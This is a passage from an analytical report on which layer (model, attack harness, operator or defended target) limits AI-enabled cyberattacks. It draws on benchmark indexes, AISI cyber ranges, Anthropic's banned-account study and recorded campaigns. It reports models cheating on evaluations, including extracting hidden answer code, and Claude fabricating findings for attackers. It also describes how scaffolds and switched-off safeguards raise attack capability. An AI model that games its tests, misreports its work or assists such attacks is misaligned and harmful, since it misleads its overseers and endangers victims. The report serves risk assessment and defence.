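Safeguards can affect the scores too. OpenAI's general model refused a task that required avoiding detection, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Unless the tester switches off the safeguards, a low score can mean either that the model refused or that it lacked the ability.

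#### A weaker model with a harness

On its own, Sonnet 5 scored 13 to Mythos's 80. Booz Allen also paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness, and reports that it then "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". Booz Allen concludes that a harness can matter at least as much as the model, which agrees with the Incalmo ablation.

The report gives this result in one sentence, without describing the harness or stating Sonnet's new score, its version or the number of runs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* takes the version to be Sonnet 5. It's also unclear how much of the index the comparison covers. If it covers only the attack on the network, the harness closed a gap of about 59 points. To match Mythos on the whole index, the harness would also have had to raise Sonnet's vulnerability score from 0 to about 74.

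Booz Allen reports no result for Mythos with the harness, so one of the four combinations is missing:

| | No harness | Attack harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 13 (Sonnet 5) | Close to Mythos alone |
| Claude Mythos | 80 | Not reported |

If the harness would add little to Mythos, either upgrade is almost enough by itself, and the two layers are substitutes. If it would add a lot, both layers still limit the system. The test network may be too easy to show which is true, because Mythos already succeeded every time it had a credential.

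As with Incalmo, part of the improvement may also come from the tools layer.

#### The flaw that only Mythos could exploit

The vulnerability tests suggest a different limit. Booz Allen reports that models of every kind did well on the planted flaw. Only Anthropic's leading models found the real one, and only Mythos analysed it well enough to exploit it. Another leading model analysed the right component correctly but then labelled it safe.

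That is an error of judgement by the model. A scaffold that made the model check again might have caught it, but Booz Allen reports no test of this. The published evidence suggests that the model still limits the discovery of difficult new flaws, while a scaffold can make up for much of a model's weakness in combining steps it already knows.

The details are less reliable than the general pattern. The same paragraph of the report gives all nine "frontier API models" a score of zero on the genuine flaw, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos exploiting it. The Next Web suggests that the zero refers to the scoring and not to every attempt. Alternatively, the nine may not have included Mythos. Eight of the 18 models also have a VRS of zero, which is odd if all kinds of model did well on the planted flaw.

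Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells defences, and it benefits if customers believe that cheap software can make an ordinary model dangerous. According to The Next Web, it released the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The firm also reports that its defensive methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%. This commercial interest matters more for a harness result that outsiders can't check than for the main ranking, where every score is public.

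#### The October update

Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on October 28. It then covered 30 models, three of which had reached what the firm calls "autonomous frontier capability". Claude Opus 5 took first place, gaining full control of the network in every attempt, both with and without a credential. The highest KCAS for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70 in less than two months. The model that scored 70 was GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring them.

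Two other models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen lacked special permission from their developers. All 30 models ran without scaffolding, so the update adds a great deal of evidence about changes in models but none about harnesses.

### How far models get in simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a whole attack. They measure how well a model can combine skills over many hours, which separate exercises can't. SaferAI's researchers criticise isolated benchmarks for not measuring this.

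The range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which matches the 60% success rate that Anterola and colleagues used.

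UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in 1 of 10 attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished in 7 of 10 attempts.

#### Where models stop

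On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that this result can't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

In narrow tests of separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but on the range it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Long attacks therefore seem to be a particular weakness of GLM-5.2, though AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. The comparison also doesn't show whether a scaffold with better memory or planning would have helped.

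The name of a range can mislead readers about what a model's failure shows. AISI built a second range, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not complete the range, so its failure was no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

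A model can fail a difficult test of one skill and still complete a whole attack, as Kimi K3 did. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program does, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 once completed the attack on the test network "The Last Ones". An attack requires only the skills used on the route the attacker takes, and the designers of this network had built a route into it.

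#### More computing at run time

Many failures happen because the test ends too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. In the narrow tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

Token budgets affect time horizons in the same way. When AISI raised the limit in its narrow tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the higher limit.

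The limits made more sense for earlier models, which lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. AISI found that giving those models a larger budget mostly raised the cost. Extra computing still doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to test it.

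A real attacker would have a budget instead of a token limit, and at about $85 for 100 million tokens, that budget would seldom be the binding constraint.

#### Zero Energy

These ranges had a deliberate weakness, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

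Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If nothing else in the setup changed, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol raised the success rate from zero to 100%, so the model was the limiting layer. A better scaffold might also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI hasn't published a test of this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate, so the range can now distinguish them only by time and cost.

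The successful models also built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can make a missing tool depends less on the tools it receives, so an analyst would have to reconsider listing "the right tool is missing" as a separate cause of failure for it.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network. The result shows that this model can get past good static defences, but not how well it would do against people who respond.

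### When a test overstates the danger

Model-only tests leave out the operator, and a capable model may be of little use to a person who can't act on its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet, and both attempted the same series of laboratory tasks.

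In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit or a slight disadvantage.

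Language models already did well on written biology tests at the time, so people judging the danger by those scores alone would have expected a larger effect on beginners than the trial found. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Its result also applies less to cyberattacks, where an agent can carry out the practical steps itself and may not need a skilled operator.

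Cheating can also inflate a score. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so this error may not come from the model alone. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

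### Elicitation

When told that model-only tests understate the danger, developers and evaluators usually respond with elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. They may write better prompts, add tools and a stronger scaffold, allow more compute, train the model further on the task or switch off its safeguards.

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, access to its unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. An outside tester would have had trouble getting any of these without OpenAI's help.

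Testers use elicitation to try to replace $P(m,s_0)$ in the earlier formula with the highest value of $P(m,s)$. They can only try some of the possible scaffolds, so their result is a lower bound on that value. To judge how close a result is to the maximum, AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It gives a model increasing amounts of compute and checks whether the model keeps solving harder tasks. If it does, a failure at the end of the test may only mean that the model needed more compute. Nobody has published a comparable check for scaffolds, where the next design could always be much better than the last.

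Elicitation also makes model-only tests less useful for comparing models. If each model gets the scaffold that suits it best, a difference between two models' scores no longer reflects only the models. Publishing each model's score with and without its scaffold would solve this, and would also show how much the scaffold adds.

#### What the rules ask for

Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The 2025 code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, and mentions scaffolding, tools and run-time computing as things to adjust. Under the code, tests should at least match what realistic attackers could do with the model and the conditions under which people are expected to use it. Testing the model alone would not meet this standard if attackers could easily build a harness.

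The Code is less specific about how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Jackson and colleagues note that its Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that there is no expert consensus on what qualifies. They want risk models to cover the whole AI system, including tools, scaffolding and interfaces.

Companies have made similar promises in their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that its evaluations should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model with the best scaffolds available at the time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that testers should consider the scaffolding, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

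All three documents assess how dangerous a single model could become. This suits a developer deciding whether to release it. It is less suited to finding the binding constraint, because a high elicited score doesn't show whether a weaker model in the same scaffold would have done equally well.

### What a cut set analysis would add

A list of minimal cut sets could record which combinations are enough. Suppose a flight-booking agent succeeds if it has a strong model, even with a bare scaffold. A weaker model also succeeds, but only in a good scaffold. Let $S$ stand for having the strong model, $W$ for the weaker one and $H$ for the good scaffold. If the top event is a successful booking,

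$$\mathrm{Top} = S + W \cdot H$$

The minimal cut sets are $\{S\}$ and $\{W, H\}$. A model-only test would find only the first, because the weaker model fails when tested alone. The minimal path sets are $\{S, W\}$ and $\{S, H\}$. Preventing all bookings therefore requires withholding the strong model and either the weaker model or the good scaffold. Someone who ranked the models by their scores when tested alone might conclude that withholding the strong one is enough.

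The list also saves tests. If the strong model is enough by itself, an evaluator who only wants to know whether bookings are possible can skip testing that model in the good scaffold. An evaluator looking for the binding constraint still needs that test, because it would show how much the scaffold adds to a strong model.

A cut set analysis has weaknesses that the tests don't. It can't show that the weaker model works in the good scaffold until someone has tested that pair. It also needs a threshold for success. Booz Allen's statement that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos provides none, while the KCAS at least gives partial credit for partial progress. A list of cut sets doesn't show how often each combination succeeds.

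The logic can also be wrong for agents. With only AND and OR gates, adding a scaffold to a strong model can never turn success into failure, but some parts Lin and colleagues added to their harness lowered GPT-5.4's scores. So for some models, $\{S\}$ might be a cut set only if nobody adds a scaffold that makes the model perform worse.

Cut sets would be most useful for organising results from crossed tests, which are scarce for cyberattacks. Booz Allen's harness result covers a single pair and has no score. The firm acknowledges it doesn't know what Chinese or open-weight models could do in optimised harnesses, though it thinks fully capable combinations already exist. Until someone tests those pairs, an analyst could only enter them as unknowns.

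## What recorded attacks show about the limiting layer

Real attackers choose their own models, scaffolds and targets. Records of their attacks therefore cover the operator and the defended target, two layers that most experiments leave out. But nobody controls what changes from one attack to the next. AI companies see what attackers asked their models to do, security firms and government agencies see what happened to the victims, and few people see both.

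### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its model Claude in malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study covers only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so it probably under-represents people who made only one crude request. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

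Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About 67% used it to develop malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection in some way. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading to other computers in a network).

This fits the estimates of Google's experts, who rated weaponization the most expensive stage of an attack on average. The study counts how often attackers turned to Claude for a technique, not how often the technique worked, so it doesn't show that lateral movement is hard for AI. Operators may have done that part by hand or never gotten into a network, or the model may have refused to help.

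### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts, which correspond only loosely to layers:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers | Closest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical skill, attempts to evade detection | Operator |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is | Model and scaffold |
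| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences | None |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the AI and not to the victim, so no part of the score measures the target's defences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero, just as an AND gate gives no output when one input is missing. Guru and colleagues chose to add instead because they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those where one part is absent or unclear. For example, Anthropic wants to notice a beginner who accidentally gets a dangerous program out of a coding agent, and a criminal who has built malware but not yet used it. Multiplication would score both at zero, because the beginner has no harmful intent and the criminal has caused no harm.

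Adding the parts can give the same score to accounts in very different situations. An account with 35, 35 and 0 points scores 70, and so does one with 24, 24 and 22. Dividing each part by its maximum and multiplying the resulting fractions gives 0 for the first account and 0.34 for the second.

Adding also removes the information that a search for the binding constraint needs. Let $T$, $V$ and $I$ be the three parts. The effect of slightly raising $T$ is

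$$\frac{\partial}{\partial T}(T + V + I) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial T}(T\,V\,I) = V\,I$$

An extra point adds the same amount to the sum wherever it comes from, so no part can limit what the others contribute, whereas in the product the value of improving one part depends on the other two, as with Birnbaum importance in a series system. Guru and colleagues accept that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Ranking accounts by this score therefore shows which are more concerning, but not what limits attackers.

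### What goes with a high score

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this is because more people were using Claude for live work inside victims' networks, though they add that better detection may have contributed. Better models may also have contributed, since part of the risk score depends on what the model can do and could rise even if the attackers stayed the same.

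Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk of any technique. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

Technical skill was a much weaker guide to the risk score. Claude had graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Because the risk score included this grade, the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques a person used had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that each accounts for, about 8% and 7%.

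The study also offers a rough comparison of scaffolds. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, the coding agent, while others used only the chat interface or the API. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only one of these, although the risk score gives extra points for agentic tools. On this evidence, just having a good commercial scaffold doesn't make an attacker more dangerous.

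### The espionage campaign of 2025

Guru and colleagues nevertheless predict that the most dangerous attackers will come to differ from the rest in having built scaffolding, software that lets a model link the stages of an attack without waiting for a person. On this view, advanced techniques will no longer distinguish attackers as more people ask models for the same ones.

The main evidence is a single campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although its range of techniques was fairly ordinary. It used 30, while the median account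 used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The group's scaffold divided the work into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The tools were mostly standard open-source security software, and the group's own programming was mainly to connect them to the model. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

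The case shows that orchestration can turn ordinary tools and a generally available model into a serious attack. It is weaker evidence that the scaffold set this group apart, because the operator was also strong and one case can't separate the two effects. A total of 100 requires full marks on all three parts, including the one that covers intent and skill, and Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

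Claude's unreliable reporting, as well as the scaffold, held the campaign back. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more truthful model would have removed the problem, and a scaffold that tested each claim automatically might have too. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the 30 targets had no confirmed intrusion. Their defences may have held, the model may have failed, or Anthropic may have banned the accounts in time.

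What distinguishes attackers is also different from what limits them. If everyone can download a good scaffold, scaffolding no longer distinguishes anyone, although every autonomous attack still depends on it. This seems to be happening already. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the 2025 group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that public software reproduces much of the scaffolding. The prediction from June may therefore soon be out of date.

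### An attacker who stalled at harder targets

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a less capable attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group apparently motivated by money. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between a private network and the internet. The attacker got in without finding any new flaw in the devices, because the owners had left the management page open to the internet and protected it with only a weak password.

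The attacker had stored plans, victims' data and notes on an unprotected server, so Amazon could read about failures as well as successes. The attacker mostly failed beyond the simplest routes, because services were patched, the necessary connections were closed, or the flaw didn't apply to the version in use. The notes on one victim described its most important systems as "well-protected". When blocked, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

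The target's defences may not have been the only limit. AWS also attributes the failure to the attacker, who had technically accurate commands from the AI but couldn't adapt when the real network differed from the plan, or repair a failed attempt. A more skilled operator might have found another way in, and so might an agent that received the error messages directly and tried again, as the scaffold in the espionage campaign allowed. The target's defences were enough to stop this combination of operator, model and scaffold, but the record doesn't establish which of the three would have had to improve for the attack to succeed.

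The limiting layer also depends on the top event. Suppose one organisation in 100 is badly protected and the attacker can only get into those. An attacker who wants one particular organisation has a 1% chance of success, so the target's defences are the limit. An attacker who will accept any victim and tries 1,000 organisations will almost certainly get into at least one. Good defences protect the organisation that has them but hardly limit the second attacker, whose results depend more on how many targets they can try. Amazon's researchers reach a similar view of the firewall campaign, where AI mainly provided efficiency and scale.

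### Attack agents that anyone can download

By late 2026, government agencies were reporting attacks in which AI agents did more of the work. On November 24, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first cases. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes software that looks for weaknesses, chooses tools, evaluates the results and plans the next step. The software typically exploits easily guessed passwords and known flaws. The number of such agents available online had almost doubled since October.

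The notice stated that every attack known to the agency had succeeded. Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave a different count in a broadcast interview. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of five attacks had succeeded, including two of the three on operators of critical infrastructure, and none had caused major disruption.

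Four out of five is not a success rate for AI agents. The victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If the true success rate is $p$ and successful attacks are $k$ times as likely to be reported as failed ones, the success rate among reported attacks is

$$\frac{k\,p}{k\,p + (1 - p)}$$

With $k = 10$, a true rate of 29% is enough to produce four successes in every five reports.

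Schütz emphasized the target, saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). But an attacker who can search widely will nearly always find a flaw somewhere, and AI can help discover more.

The UK's NCSC largely agrees. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker lacked before. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, largely because ready-made attack software now works with cheap open models or illegally resold access. If that is right, skilled labour, which belongs to the operator layer, used to limit attacks,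 and models and scaffolds together have relaxed that limit. About a week later, the agency gave the model more weight. UK NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

#### Whether an attack still needs an operator

In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack run by AI from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that combined several agents and models, looked for newly patched flaws and attacked websites that hadn't yet installed the patch, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion.

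A year earlier, Anthropic had considered the model's false claims an obstacle to this, but they may matter less when an attacker can try again elsewhere. After one software patch in October, hundreds of supposed attack methods appeared within days, and Google found that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. The automated tools also left obvious traces, so a defender who was watching would have had a better chance of stopping them.

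Such a pipeline still has an operator. People wrote the software, supplied access to the models and set it running. But work done once at the beginning can now serve many attacks, so there is less need for a skilled person during each one.

### What the records can't show

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. The attacker in Amazon's case used at least two commercial models, one for most of the work and another for help with lateral movement inside a victim's network. The company behind the first model would have recorded plenty of preparation but no lateral movement. If many attackers divide their work like this, the 6.5% figure depends partly on which company collected the data.

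The study also includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Careful attackers are harder to catch, and they may differ in relevant ways, such as skill and the quality of their scaffold. A weak correlation between skill and risk among detected accounts could therefore be stronger or absent among all attackers.

Anthropic designed the score, supplied the data and used its own model to grade skill. Guru and colleagues re-ranked the accounts without the skill grade. The top six kept their order, and the rank correlation over all 832 accounts was 0.96, so the skill grade has little effect on the ranking. This check doesn't test the rest of the score, which was the same in both versions, and nobody outside Anthropic has compared the scores with what happened to victims.

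Wider collections avoid the dependence on one company but contain less detail. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, and only 119 name the model. The share in which AI carried out attack work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. That increase is large even allowing for the quality of the data, though *AI Hacking Incidents* states that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up.

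More detail still wouldn't replace an experiment. A recorded attack is one outcome for one combination of layers, and the number of failed attempts behind it is usually unknown. Nobody can rerun the espionage campaign with a worse scaffold, or repeat the firewall attack on the same 600 devices with a better model.

### Where the records and the experiments disagree

The recorded attacks support the Incalmo and Booz Allen tests on one point: an attacker doesn't need the strongest model if the software around it is good. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and some of them stole data from many organisations at once. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

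In most of the crossed experiments on ordinary tasks, the model explained more of the variation in results than the scaffold did, whereas Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to distinguish attackers from one another. Much of this apparent conflict comes from who was compared. All 832 accounts in the study used Claude, so it couldn't show differences between companies' models.

The disagreement about targets is harder to settle. Amazon recommends patches, strong passwords and a second login check as the most effective defence, and the attacker it described failed against organisations that had them. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened Zero Energy network every time. The models and operators in the two cases were very different, and defences that stop one pipeline may fail against another. The target can therefore be the limiting layer for a low-skilled criminal in February but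 not for a team with the best model in December.

The scaffold appears to matter more for finding new flaws in the recorded attacks than in Booz Allen's tests, where only Mythos could exploit the genuine flaw. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had weaker Claude models search for flaws around the clock. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month, and the group's own laboratory work confirmed several others in a security product. Weeks of automated searching may make up for a weaker model, or these flaws may have been easier to find than Booz Allen's. Anthropic hasn't published enough about them to tell.
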